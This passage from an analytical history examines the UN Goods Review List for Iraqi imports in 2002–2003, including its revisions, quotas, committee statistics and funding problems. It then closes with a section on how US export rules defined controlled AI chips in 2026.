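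Both plans allowed 90 days for the review, but they gave the United States very different leverage. If the programme expired when the review ended, the United States could refuse to renew it until the other members accepted its additions. A US official confirmed to Kerr that Washington had linked renewal to the additions.

On 3 December the United States asked for another 18 days, while Britain still wanted 180. According to Giraldo's *Letter dated 20 January 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Colombia* (2003), several delegations said they would accept a short extension only if six more months were guaranteed afterwards. Iraq's ambassador called the idea "silly". Reopening the list also let Russia ask for changes. Lavrov told the Council that Moscow might want to remove some items, such as certain trucks, according to Dawn's *US seeks addition to list of banned items*.

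The next day the Council unanimously adopted a compromise, *Resolution 1447* (2002). It renewed the programme for 180 days and decided "to consider necessary adjustments" to the list, for adoption within 30 days. This was a weaker commitment than in resolution 1382, where the Council had promised to adopt a list already attached to the resolution. A member that disliked the American additions could now let the deadline pass without putting the programme at risk.

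### The vote of 30 December

The United States circulated its draft on 20 December and wanted a vote before 1 January, when five new members would join the Council. France and others had objected to listing atropine and Cipro because both have ordinary medical uses. The United States agreed to limit the review to cases that went beyond normal civilian use.

On 30 December the Council adopted resolution 1454 by 13 votes to none, with Russia and Syria abstaining. The changes took effect the next day.

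Russia objected to the inclusion of trucks. Fox News' *U.N. Security Council Votes for New Restrictions on Iraqi Imports* reports that the revised list covered trucks with a payload of 20 tons or more, including the Kamaz-6520, a Russian dump truck. Lavrov argued that Iraq needed such trucks for water, sanitation and oil refining. Dawn's *Moscow opposes expansion of sanctions* (2002) reports that he said Russia had not used its veto because the list was "not a denial list" and the Council would soon review it again. The rules did allow the committee to approve listed items, but it went on to approve fewer than one in eight of the contracts it received that included them. Vehicles and mobile cranes were the most common listed items in those contracts.

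Syria's ambassador complained that his government had not had time to study the changes to a technical document of more than 300 pages. He also thought the Council should be discussing how to lift the sanctions. His first complaint was reasonable, since members had the draft for only ten days, over Christmas, though they had known the main American requests for a month.

Some diplomats took the additions as a sign that the United States and Britain were preparing for war, but American and British diplomats called them routine. Antidotes and satellite-navigation jammers would have mattered to an Iraqi army facing an American invasion, but many of the other additions had no obvious connection to an invasion.

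### What the Council changed

The changes to the list fill five and a half pages of Annex A to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1454* (2002). Most fall into five kinds.

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| New technologies | Satellite-navigation jammers; carbon nanotubes |
| Lower thresholds | Low-bed trailers that carry 20 tonnes, down from 30 |
| Added components | Pump casings; doors and seals for large sterilisers |
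| Deleted exemptions | Weather radar |
| Limits on quantity | Atropine; pesticides; media for growing bacteria |

Some of the new entries covered technologies far from ordinary trade in 2002, such as carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms), which were mostly studied in laboratories. Others covered familiar civilian goods, such as flight simulators for airliners and radio or television transmitters of more than 1 kilowatt. A boat longer than 15 metres that could exceed 20 knots needed review if it had corrosion-resistant firefighting pumps and nozzles, so the list could cover a harbour fireboat.

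The trailer entry shows how a lower threshold can still exempt some goods. The drafters lowered the payload threshold from 30 tonnes to 20 and the width threshold from 3 metres to 2. But the new entry covered only trailers that also had a low bed, at least three axles and tyres above a certain size. As worded, it left out a 40-tonne trailer with two axles.

The truck entry, by contrast, covered any truck with even one of the features named, such as all-wheel drive, a reinforced chassis or an engine of 370 horsepower or more. Fox News reported that certain trucks under 20 tons became easier to import, but a light truck with all-wheel drive still needed review. The entry also covered any chassis "capable of attachments such as hoists, cranes, drills", a phrase that a cautious expert could have applied to many ordinary trucks.

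The drafters presumably listed components to stop Iraq from buying a pump in pieces or keeping an old one running with new parts. They applied the same idea to tyres, so the list now included heavy-duty tyres and the moulds for making them.

The drafters deleted the exemption for weather radar and added an entry for equipment for "meteorological observation, modelling and simulation, and/or forecasting", with another for the software. Wind forecasts are useful for artillery and for spreading chemical agents, which may explain the change. But neither entry has a threshold, so under a literal reading even a rain gauge could have gone to the committee.

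The drafters also made some definitions less exact. Previously, an alloy counted as corrosion-resistant if it contained more than 40 per cent nickel. The new limit is "40 +/- 2 percent", which leaves it unclear whether a valve made of an alloy with 39 per cent nickel is on the list. Two unrelated entries, for a type of radio equipment and for broadcast transmitters, also have the same code.

### Limits on quantity

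The compromise over atropine introduced a new kind of entry. Atropine, certain antibiotics, organophosphate pesticides (which are chemically related to nerve agents) and growth media (nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria or cells) were worrying only in bulk, so the Council required review only for purchases above a consumption rate, the quantity OIP judged normal for civilian use.

| Goods | Civilian use | Concern in bulk |
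|---|---|---|
| Atropine stronger than 0.6 milligrams per millilitre, and several other antidotes | Heart treatment, anaesthesia, poisoning | Protecting troops from chemical weapons |
| Ciprofloxacin (Cipro), doxycycline, gentamycin, streptomycin | Treating infections | Protecting troops from biological weapons |
| Organophosphate pesticides | Farming | Use as poisons or raw material |
| Growth media in powder or concentrated liquid form | Diagnosis, making vaccines | Growing biological agents |

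Phosphides, autoinjectors and one kind of activated carbon also had quantity limits. The carbon entry was narrower than news reports suggested. It covered only carbon tested and certified as effective against chemical weapons agents, so a waterworks could still buy ordinary filter carbon in any amount. The annex names pralidoxime but not obidoxime, a similar drug and one of the two antidotes that American officials had complained about.

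Phosphides had a simpler rule as well. Iraq's grain silos used Phostoxin, an aluminium phosphide fumigant, to kill insects. A note to the entry exempted phosphide shipped with grain from review if there were no more than 20 grams per tonne of grain. A supplier sending 50,000 tonnes of wheat could therefore include up to one tonne of phosphide, and could calculate that limit without asking anyone.

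Consumption rates were harder to apply. An official could classify a pump from its data sheet, but for an antibiotic the official needed to know how much Iraq normally used and had already ordered. OIP could keep a running total because every contract under the programme passed through it. A supplier had no such record, so it could not tell whether other companies' orders had already used up most of the allowance.

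The Council gave the Secretary-General 60 days to develop the rates and left their approval to OIP. OIP was to base them on typical civilian use at different times of year, which makes sense especially for pesticides. It also had to weigh both getting medicine to Iraqis quickly and giving the Council a chance to prevent stockpiling. The Secretariat would approve a purchase within the rate, and the committee would review anything above it.

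When it set a rate, OIP had to avoid treating a shortage as normal. Iraqi hospitals had bought less than they needed for years, partly because of the sanctions. In his November assessment, Annan had attributed shortages of pre-anaesthetic drugs, a group that includes atropine, to committee members' worries about dual use. A rate based on recent consumption would have made those shortages permanent, but a generous one would have let the government save some of the drugs for its army.

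Until the rates were ready, OIP had to process these goods under the procedures of resolution 1409, so for two months a large order of atropine seems to have counted as unlisted. A rate also could not affect drugs that Iraq had already stored, and the American complaint was partly about imports from the previous two years.

### The gentamycin order

OIP introduced the rates on 1 March 2003 as annual quotas, so it seems to have dropped the seasonal adjustment. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to resolutions 1447 (2002), 1472 (2003)* (2003) describes the first results. OIP received 12 applications worth $53 million that contained goods with quotas, but those goods (growth media, pesticides, doxycycline and gentamycin) accounted for only $1.2 million.

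Most of the orders were well within the quotas, and OIP approved them as unlisted goods. The exception was an agricultural contract for 50,000 kilograms of gentamycin powder, which exceeded the quota by about 5,800 kilograms. OIP applied the list procedures only to the excess. Under the old system, a member worried about the powder could have held up the entire contract.

The figures imply an annual quota of about 44 tonnes for one antibiotic, gentamycin. OIP had evidently allowed for a great deal of veterinary use, and an order within that limit seems unlikely to have left Iraqi farms short. It is less clear whether the quota was low enough to prevent a military stockpile, since an army needs far less gentamycin than a country's livestock does. OIP stopped processing applications six weeks after the quotas began, so the committee may never have ruled on the amount above the quota.

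Twelve applications are too few to judge the quotas by, but they suggest that OIP could administer the quotas without much delay, at least for a buyer whose purchases all went through one office.

### A record of doubtful orders

The Council also told UNMOVIC and the IAEA to keep a record of certain applications for use in later reviews. There were three grounds for making an entry:

- the application contained an item that could contribute to banned weapons or increase Iraq's conventional military strength;
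- the experts could not tell whether an item's specifications put it on the list;
- the quantity was larger than civilian use normally required, and the item had possible military uses.

The committee could also ask Iraq to explain an apparent stockpile and ask OIP to investigate.

An entry in the record did not affect the application. If a ministry ordered 500 unlisted pumps for a small waterworks, UNMOVIC would note the quantity and the ministry would still get its pumps. Colin Rowat, an economist who analysed the resolution for the mailing list of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, pointed out that the information could not yet influence contracts but would help later reviewers judge how well the list worked.

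This was a sensible way to deal with doubts about unlisted goods. Under the old system, a government could act on a vague suspicion only by placing a hold. Now an expert could record the suspicion, and the Council could decide later whether enough similar orders had arrived to justify a new entry. The Council accepted that some suspicious goods would reach Iraq in the meantime. Collecting enough cases would also take time, and the war began less than three months after the vote.

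The second ground could also have improved the list's drafting. If suppliers kept sending applications for chip-making equipment that the experts could not classify, the Council would have seen from the record that the entry needed rewriting.

### Whether the list could get shorter

The Council asked its committee to recommend "additions to, and/or deletions from" the list. In December 2002 nearly all the changes were additions. MEES's *Security Council Votes To Increase Dual-Use Items On GRL* (2003) counted more than 50 new items. The Council removed no entry outright. In Annex A, "delete" and "remove" appear five times as instructions to change an entry, and each time the drafters took out an exemption or a limiting condition, so more goods needed review.

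The drafters also left alone some entries that they could have relaxed. Annex A changes neither the entry for optical fibre cable nor the 28,000-Mtops threshold for computers, although the United States had more than doubled its own threshold for several countries that March, to 190,000 Mtops.

Russia's experience suggests why removals were difficult. Any member of the committee could block a recommendation, and any permanent member of the Council could veto a change. In principle, these rules protected the list equally against additions and removals, but the programme had to be renewed every six months, and a government willing to let it lapse could demand something in return for renewing it. The United States made that threat in November. Russia could hardly have made the same threat, because its companies were among the main sellers to Iraq under the programme.

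The new record was also better suited to finding items to add to the list than items to remove. UNMOVIC had to note an unlisted item that looked dangerous, but it did not have to note that a listed truck was still in civilian use a year after delivery. The Council partly made up for this by telling OIP, UNMOVIC and the IAEA to recommend changes that would help humanitarian goods move faster. Their experts saw every application and had no export interests, so they were probably the best source of proposals for removal. A permanent member could still have vetoed any change they proposed.

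The process could therefore have shortened the list if the permanent members had agreed. The easier terms for some lighter trucks show that limited relaxation was possible, though only in a resolution that extended the list elsewhere. One revision, made while the United States was preparing for war, does not show that the list would have kept growing in calmer years.

### The end of the list

The Council had scheduled its next thorough review for early March 2003 and another before the phase ended on 3 June. It did not change the list again. The UN withdrew its international staff from Iraq and suspended the programme there on 17 March, and the American-led invasion began three days later.

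Between 17 March and 12 May, OIP in New York received another 843 applications, worth $1.8 billion, for contracts that Saddam Hussein's government had signed. They came fastest in the first three weeks of the war, perhaps because suppliers hoped to get their contracts registered while there was still a programme to pay for them.

On 14 April Sevan told the committee that OIP would stop processing the Iraqi government's contracts for the time being. Oil exports had ceased, which left too little money to pay for the contracts. By mid-May, 3,611 fully processed applications worth $7.16 billion were unfunded.

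The halt left unresolved 284 applications that contained listed items and were worth $980 million. Of these, 55 were waiting for a contract amendment, usually because the supplier wanted to remove the listed goods. The supplier needed the buyer's agreement, but the Iraqi ministries that had signed the contracts no longer had anyone to give it. Another 13 suppliers had asked for impact assessments, but the UN observers who would have helped prepare them had left Iraq.

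On 22 May 2003 the Council adopted resolution 1483, which lifted the sanctions on civilian trade and kept the ban on arms. Iraq could now import a computer or a dump truck without the committee's permission, so the Goods Review List was no longer needed. The resolution gave the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP) six months to close the programme. According to OIP's *Programme News* (2004), UN staff spent that time working with Iraqi experts and the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led occupation government, to decide which of the approved contracts Iraq still needed. The programme ended on 21 November, and the Authority took over the remaining deliveries.

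## Judging the results

The Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP) processed contracts under the Goods Review List from July 2002 to April 2003, and most of them never went to the sanctions committee. By late March, OIP had processed 6,314 contracts and approved 5,039 of them, or 80 per cent, because they contained nothing on the list, according to its *Iraqi Oil Exports Plunge With Onset of War* (2003). Deliveries to Iraq did not speed up to match, mainly because the programme was running out of money.

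### How many contracts contained listed items

The UN published running totals but did not always count the same thing. The October figures below come from the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, and the December figures come from Pleuger's *Letter dated 6 March 2003 from the Chairman* (2003). The figures for January and mid-March come from two of the Office's weekly updates, *Iraqi Oil-for-Food Exports Generate $174 million For Week* (2003) and *Iraqi Oil Exports and Revenues Rise* (2003). The last row comes from the Secretary-General's final report on the list, issued in May 2003.

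| Date | Contracts counted | With listed items | Share | Decided by the committee | Approved by the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2002 | 3,148 reviewed by the experts | 108 | 3.3% | 25 | 12 |
| 31 December 2002 | 4,563 processed by OIP | 193 | 4.2% | 74 | about 18 |
| Mid-January 2003 | 4,838 processed by OIP | 207 | 4.3% | 103 | 24 |
| Mid-March 2003 | 6,129 processed by OIP | 314 | 5.1% | 161 | 32 |
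| Late March 2003 | 6,314 processed by OIP | 332 | 5.3% | 179 | 34 |
| 12 May 2003 | not given | 284 | not given | 179 | 21 |

Pleuger describes the December share as a percentage of the contracts that UNMOVIC and the IAEA had reviewed. But 193 is 4.2 per cent of the 4,563 contracts that OIP had processed, a larger group that, in October's count, included contracts still waiting for the experts. As a percentage of OIP's total, the October share was only 2.7 per cent, so the share roughly doubled by late March. By value it reached 10 per cent.

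The share probably rose because the experts cleared the easy contracts first. In late March, suppliers still had not answered technical questions about 987 contracts worth $3 billion, and these were more likely than the average contract to contain a listed item. The totals also leave out anything Iraq never ordered because its officials expected a refusal. Listed goods therefore made up more than 5 per cent of what Iraq wanted to buy.

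The drop to 284 in May is harder to explain, since OIP had kept processing contracts until 14 April. The May figure covers only contracts the Iraqi government signed, not those UN agencies placed for northern Iraq. It may also leave out contracts from which suppliers had already removed the listed goods.

Besides vehicles and mobile cranes, the Secretary-General's examples of listed items include vaccines, corrosion-resistant pumps, breathing apparatus, laboratory equipment and telecommunications equipment. He did not mention computers, so the 28,000-Mtops threshold seems to have caught few or no contracts.

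### What the committee did with them

In July 2002 Mike O'Brien, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the Goods Review List was "not a denial list" (Hansard, 2002). The committee would weigh the military risk of each listed item against its humanitarian benefit, but in practice it refused most of them.

By late March the committee had decided 179 contracts and approved 34 of them, or 19 per cent. It had denied another 50, which suppliers could still appeal. A further 51 had lapsed because the supplier did not petition in time, and the committee had turned down 30 for a "high risk of diversion to military use", presumably after an appeal. These three groups make up 131 refusals, or 73 per cent. The weekly update does not account for the other 14.

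The committee was even stricter by value. The approved contracts were worth $16.4 million out of $239 million, or 7 per cent. Approved contracts averaged about half a million dollars, and refused ones about $1.7 million.

The Secretary-General's report of May 2003 gives a lower approval rate of 11.8 per cent, or 21 of the same 179 contracts. But the committee had already approved 24 by mid-January, so 21 cannot be the full total. The May report may have counted only the Iraqi government's contracts, although that would not explain why its total is still 179. The 19 per cent in the weekly update looks more reliable.

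Pleuger's figures for December have a similar problem. Of the 74 contracts decided by then, the committee had denied 45 and rejected 8, and 3 had lapsed, which leaves about 18 approvals. One paragraph puts the value of the 45 denied contracts at $27 million, but the separate figures for oil equipment and other goods add up to 45 contracts worth $70.4 million. The larger sum is almost certainly right. If the smaller one were right, the approved and lapsed contracts would have been worth some $54 million, but even by late March the committee's approvals came to only $16.4 million. On the larger figure, the committee had refused about nine-tenths of the value it had considered by December, about the same share as in March.

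The committee also approved a smaller share of contracts over time, with 12 of the first 25 approved but only 22 of the next 154. The early cases may have been easier, or members may have become more cautious as war approached. It is hard to tell because the UN's figures do not show which members objected.

In the committee's defense, it received the cases that were still unsettled after suppliers had had the chance to remove or contest a listed item. Many of these were for heavy vehicles, and Iraqi ministries had a record of buying trucks for the army. Still, suppliers of listed goods faced something much closer to a ban than O'Brien had suggested.

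### Re-examining the old holds

The UN also had to deal with the contracts that were already on hold. At the end of June 2002 there were 2,202 of them, worth over $5.4 billion. Under paragraph 18 of the new procedures, OIP sorted them into two categories:

- Category A contracts contained goods on the 1051 lists. OIP returned them to the suppliers, who could apply again.
- Category B contracts contained no such goods. OIP sent them to UNMOVIC and the IAEA, whose experts checked them against the new list.

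Category A was small, with 171 contracts worth $315 million. Suppliers resubmitted only 33 of them, about a fifth, by April 2003, and 11 of those were approved.

The experts reassessed 1,860 contracts in Category B, worth $4.68 billion. They began with 14 contracts worth $7.62 million in July, according to UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved*. By the end of December they had cleared 969, worth over $1.6 billion, found listed items in 119, and were waiting for information on 753, worth almost $2.6 billion. By 14 April 2003 OIP had approved 1,175 of the contracts, or 63 per cent of Category B by number and 51 per cent by value. These included some from which suppliers had removed listed goods.

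One of them was an $80 million contract for two gas turbines at the Dibis power plant, which a committee member had put on hold in December 2000. In October 2002 the supplier sent the technical details the experts had asked for. The experts found no listed items in the contract, and OIP approved it, according to the Office of the Iraq Programme's *Weekly Update* (2002).

OIP recorded why members had held the first 760 contracts that the experts cleared:

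| Reason for the original hold | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing technical specifications | 388 | 51% |
| Possible use in weapons of mass destruction | 117 | 15% |
| Disagreement over the 1051 lists | 101 | 13% |
| Further evaluation | 92 | 12% |
| Questions about the end use or end user | 47 | 6% |
| Oil equipment not directly needed to raise exports | 15 | 2% |

The second and third rows are the most informative. In 218 cases a member had suspected a link to banned weapons or argued that the goods were on the 1051 lists, but the experts then found none of the goods on a longer list that the same governments had helped to write. Members had therefore been putting holds on goods that they were unwilling or unable to name as suspect when they had to agree on a text, though this doesn't prove that the goods were harmless.

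The governments that placed the holds had some ability to pick out sensitive contracts, but they also stopped many others. By December the experts had found listed items in 6.4 per cent of the old Category B contracts, compared with about 2.7 per cent of the rest. With Category A included, roughly 290 of the 2,202 contracts on hold, or 13 per cent, contained listed goods.

The list was only partly responsible for clearing the backlog. Pleuger reports that committee members themselves released contracts worth about $2.2 billion during 2002, while the re-examination released about $1.7 billion. The first figure probably includes many of the Russian contracts that the United States unblocked while seeking Moscow's support.

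### Whether questions replaced holds

By 31 October 2002 the official number of contracts on hold was zero. But the experts had put questions to the suppliers of 1,017 of the 1,860 old contracts, worth $3.3 billion, or 71 per cent of the total value. The change of status made no immediate difference to an Iraqi power station waiting for a transformer.

The number of contracts awaiting information was 1,152 in October, 1,186 in January and 987 in late March, so it began to fall about when OIP had predicted. But the old contracts explain only part of the backlog. In October, at most 300 or so of the contracts awaiting information were newer ones. By January more than 400 were, because the number of old ones had dropped to 753 while the total had hardly changed. The experts were evidently asking a lot of questions about new contracts too, even though suppliers now had to fill in the standard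 information sheets.

A fairer comparison includes the listed items. In June 2002, 2,202 contracts worth $5.4 billion were on hold. By late March, about 1,300 contracts worth $4.2 billion were either awaiting information or contained listed goods that the committee had not approved. The number had fallen by about two-fifths, but the value by less than a quarter. OIP had handled several thousand new contracts over the same period, so a smaller proportion of Iraq's trade was held up than before.

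Some of the delay therefore moved from the committee to the experts' questions. This new delay was easier to end, because the experts faced a deadline once a supplier answered, whereas answering a committee member had not guaranteed that a hold would end.

It is less clear how many suppliers did answer. Some of the fall between January and March may have come from contracts that lapsed because suppliers had not answered within 180 days. The experts had sent many of their questions in September and October, so the largest group of unanswered contracts would have lapsed in March and April, just as OIP stopped work. The Secretary-General's last report does not separate the 685 old contracts that OIP had not approved into those still under review and those that were void.

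### Approval without money

An approved contract could go ahead only if the escrow account had money for it, and the shortage of funds grew worse as approvals sped up.

| Date | Approved contracts without funds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2002 | 1,552 | $2.98 billion |
| Mid-January 2003 | 2,329 | $4.4 billion |
| Mid-March 2003 | 2,642 | $5.4 billion |
| Late March 2003 | 2,755 | $5.6 billion |
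| 12 May 2003 | 3,611 | $7.16 billion |

By the first week of the war, the contracts waiting for funds were worth more than those that had been on hold in June 2002. Between October and late March, OIP approved another $5.8 billion of unlisted goods, while the value of unfunded contracts rose by $2.6 billion. In effect, nearly half of the newly approved goods were left waiting for funds. In February 2002, OIP had warned of such a shortfall.

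Iraq had signed more contracts than it could pay for. By the end of October 2002 it had submitted contracts worth $45 billion for its central and southern governorates, but only about $35 billion was available for them. Even if the UN had then stopped reviewing imports, more than a fifth of the contracts' value would have had no funding. OIP repeatedly advised the Iraqi government to plan for less, but the government kept raising its budgets, mostly for sectors that already had enough money.

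Oil revenue was also falling. Exports dropped from over 2 million barrels a day in 2000 to under 1 million in the summer of 2002. Iraq had stopped exporting for 30 days that spring, which cost the programme over $1.2 billion. It was also demanding illegal surcharges from its oil buyers. The committee began setting the official oil price after the oil had been shipped, to leave buyers less profit from which to pay the surcharges. Buyers then bought less because they could not know the price in advance. Exports recovered to 1.6 million barrels a day in October, which OIP attributed partly to the end of the high premiums that middlemen had charged. The Secretary-General's report of November 2002 estimated that low exports had cost the programme about $4 billion since the end of May.

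The accounting rules made the shortage worse. Money from one 180-day phase could pay only for contracts from that phase, so contracts from one phase could go unfunded while another phase had money left over. Sevan (2002), in *Statement by Benon V. Sevan*, asked the Council to treat all the money as a single fund. Electricity and water and sanitation, where holds had done much of their damage, were also among the worst funded sectors. Over the first eleven phases, electricity received 66 per cent of its planned budget and water and sanitation 61 per cent, while food received nearly all of its budget.

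Contracts could also stall after funding was available. In October 2002, nothing had arrived under 888 contracts, worth $1.76 billion, for which the bank had issued letters of credit more than a year earlier. In another 322 cases, Iraq's central bank had not asked for a letter of credit within 90 days of approval.

Goods that arrived were sometimes of little use. Sevan told the Council about medicines close to their expiry date, damaged vehicles and equipment with essential parts missing. Suppliers still got their money, and the rules did not let Iraqi buyers put ordinary protections against bad goods into their contracts. OIP had been proposing a remedy since 1999, and the committee was still discussing it in December 2002.

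Total deliveries rose from just under $25 billion at the end of October 2002 to almost $26.9 billion in mid-March 2003, or roughly $420 million a month. That is more than the average of about $350 million a month since the programme began, but the small early phases pull that average down, so the figures show no sign of a surge. Manufacturers needed time to build and ship what OIP had approved, so a power station ordered in the autumn could hardly have arrived by March.

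Many suppliers gained nothing from approval. In May 2003, after the Council had voted to end the programme, the Office of the Iraq Programme announced in its *Notice to Suppliers and Permanent Missions Concerning Contract Applications* that it could not process contracts further unless they were both approved and funded.

### The Secretary-General and the humanitarian critics

Annan assessed the procedures favourably in November 2002, but called his assessment preliminary because they had been running for only four months. He found that everyone involved could now follow the process, that each step had a predictable time limit, and that the experts applied clear and consistent criteria for dual use. As a result, OIP could approve many goods that members had often put on hold before. His office helped to run the system it was judging, but the processing figures support his findings on speed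 and consistency.

He was too optimistic about listed items. He thought the new procedures drew more attention to the humanitarian harm of refusing them, and that this would let the committee approve them with checks on their end use. At the time, the committee had approved about half of the contracts it had decided on, but over the following months it refused most such contracts.

Annan also accepted that faster approvals had limits, writing that the programme "was never intended to be a substitute for normal economic activity". Critics of the sanctions went further and argued that no import procedure, however quick, could restore the economy while the embargo lasted. Lavrov had made this argument when the Council adopted the list. *Officials Urge U.N. to Extend Iraq Oil for Food Plan* (Rizvi, 2002) described UN officials as aware that continued sanctions could kill thousands more Iraqis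 through hunger and disease.

The UN's own reports support much of the critics' case. Oil-for-Food paid for desks and textbooks, but teachers' pay stayed so low that it harmed the quality of schooling. In the north, the UN delivered equipment that local authorities could not afford to maintain. About 60 per cent of Iraqis had no income apart from the monthly food ration, and many sold part of it to buy other necessities. Half a million tonnes of raw or partly treated sewage still went into the rivers every day. Faster decisions on pumps would have helped with the sewage but not with the other problems, because the programme supplied goods and people needed wages.

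In central and southern Iraq, the proportion of underweight children under five fell from 23 per cent in 1996 to 10 per cent in 2002, and acute malnutrition fell by half. Defenders of the programme could cite these improvements, but nearly all of them came before the Goods Review List, while the committee was still reviewing contracts one by one, and holds had rarely affected food.

The United States and Britain often blamed Baghdad for the suffering. Comparing the north with the rest of Iraq is a rough test of that claim, because the UN ran the programme in the north itself. Chronic malnutrition fell more in the north (by 56 per cent, compared with a quarter elsewhere), but acute malnutrition fell less (by 20 per cent, compared with half elsewhere). The north also had extra feeding programmes and its own history of conflict, so the comparison doesn't settle who was to blame.

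The critics were right that a list could not revive the economy, but that is an objection to the embargo, not the list. As long as the Council insisted on an embargo, the list was a better way to run it than the holds.

### Kickbacks and purchases outside the programme

Experts compared a pump with the Goods Review List by looking at its materials and flow rate. This comparison would not have revealed that a supplier had charged $110,000 for a $100,000 pump and handed the difference to the Iraqi government, because the pump's specifications would have been the same. The Independent Inquiry Committee later established that Iraq had collected kickbacks in this way on a large scale.

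Under the new procedures the committee could no longer stop an overpriced contract for unlisted goods. But its members had almost never used holds for that purpose, so the Council gave up little protection against corruption.

Kickbacks also weakened the list as a security measure by giving Iraq money the UN did not control. Smuggled oil brought in far more, as GAO had estimated before the Council adopted the list. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a later history based partly on Iraqi declarations and captured computer data, describes how Iraq spent money abroad between 1999 and 2002. State trading companies under the Military Industrialisation Commission, which ran Iraq's arms industry, bought through private firms in Iraq and abroad, using chains of middlemen and foreign bank accounts.

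Through this network, Iraq imported at least 380 engines from SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles. It used some of the goods it bought to build the Al Samoud-2, a missile that UNMOVIC ruled in February 2003 was banned. It also sought gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite-positioning equipment for missile guidance. The Goods Review List or the arms ban covered goods of this kind, but nobody submitted an application for them, so the experts in New York could not review them.

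UNMOVIC found a different pattern for chemical and biological goods. Iraq bought some dual-use chemicals and equipment outside the UN's procedures in those years, but it later declared most of them, and UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had used them for weapons. Iraq may have made some of these purchases to avoid a slow committee rather than to hide a weapons project.

UNMOVIC's history suggests that the anti-smuggling measures the United States and Britain dropped from their original proposal were important. A longer list or stricter thresholds would have made no difference to the missile engines, but better border checks might have.

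### What the record can show about security

The figures are good evidence about workload, but much weaker evidence about whether the list kept weapons-related goods out of Iraq.

The results are hard to judge partly because refused goods leave no shipment to inspect, so nobody can observe how they would have been used. When the committee rejected 30 contracts because of a high risk of diversion, it may have kept trucks from the Iraqi army or from a water ministry.

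The UN could in principle have checked whether approved goods were diverted. A specialist team had done this fairly thoroughly for oil equipment. By March 2003 the committee had approved 468 oil contracts on condition of monitoring, suppliers had delivered goods under 347 of them, and the team had inspected the goods from 323 of those. But most of the oil contracts predated the list. Many of the contracts approved under the new procedures had been neither paid for nor delivered when the UN withdrew its staff on 17 March, and all end-use checks stopped that day.

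Diversion can also happen years after delivery. UNMOVIC found that before 1991 Iraq had equipped its biological weapons programme largely with machines from civilian laboratories, which had bought them for legitimate work. A statement of end use could have been honest when the supplier signed it. Nine months of data, most of it about paperwork, would not have revealed a case like this.

UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use its declared imports for banned weapons from 1996 to 1998, when exporters notified the UN of dual-use sales and inspectors could visit the buyers. After the inspectors left, Iraq stopped sending its own notifications and expanded its purchasing network. UNMOVIC concluded that only a combination of national export controls, international notification and on-site inspections could give enough confidence about dual-use goods. The Goods Review List operated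 without inspections for most of the short time it was in force, because they resumed only in late November 2002 and lasted less than four months.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The list was less than a year old when the invasion began and could not have disarmed Iraq, so it should not get credit for this result. The Council also had to decide what to let into the country before anyone knew what the search would find, so the result doesn't show that the list was unnecessary.

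## How controlled compute is defined in 2026

The Goods Review List had one main limit for computers, 28,000 Mtops for a whole machine. Governments have no single equivalent for AI hardware. As of December 2026, the United States controls AI chips by their speed. Since November it has also controlled the supply of chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Some researchers have proposed a treaty limit on how many chips anyone may keep together without inspection. The European Union and some US states regulate developers who use a great deal of computation to train a model, rather than the hardware itself.

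### Measuring a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues US export licences, lists AI chips in entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them in entry 4A090. Both entries depend on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because engineers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

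Nvidia's H200, for example, can do 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Nvidia advertises about twice that speed for calculations that skip zeros, but the formula doesn't use that figure. The older H100 has the same processor and less memory, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank), so its TPP is the same.

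The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped CTP, the measure on the Iraq list, partly because it did not distinguish cheap systems built from ordinary processors from specialised vector machines. The replacement did not count calculations on short numbers. Developers can train neural networks with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, so a measure for AI chips has to count those calculations.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The Compute Law Blog sets out most of the current thresholds:

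| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with TPP of 4,800 or more, or with TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | Chips with TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or with TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory that transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |
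| 4A090 | Computers and assemblies that contain 3A090.a or 3A090.b chips |

The H200's processor measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 19, so it meets both tests in 3A090.a. The TPP of the H100 and H200 is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold and almost ten times the 1,600 threshold. IFP describes both chips as almost ten times over the TPP threshold, which is true only of the lower one.

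The density test stops a manufacturer from dividing a powerful chip into several small ones that each have a TPP below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 stays below the density threshold of 5.92 only if it is larger than 270 square millimetres, and large chips cost more to make. The rules are looser for consumer chips, because 3A090.a and 3A090.b exclude any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centres.

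### Chips built to fit under the thresholds

Chip designers have designed products to fall outside each version of the entry. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip came under 3A090 only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later slowed the H100's connections in the same way to make the H800.

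BIS responded a year later with a rule of the same name, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the data-exchange condition with performance density. According to Mondaq, the rule also required exporters to notify BIS about some chips in a "gray zone" below the new threshold.

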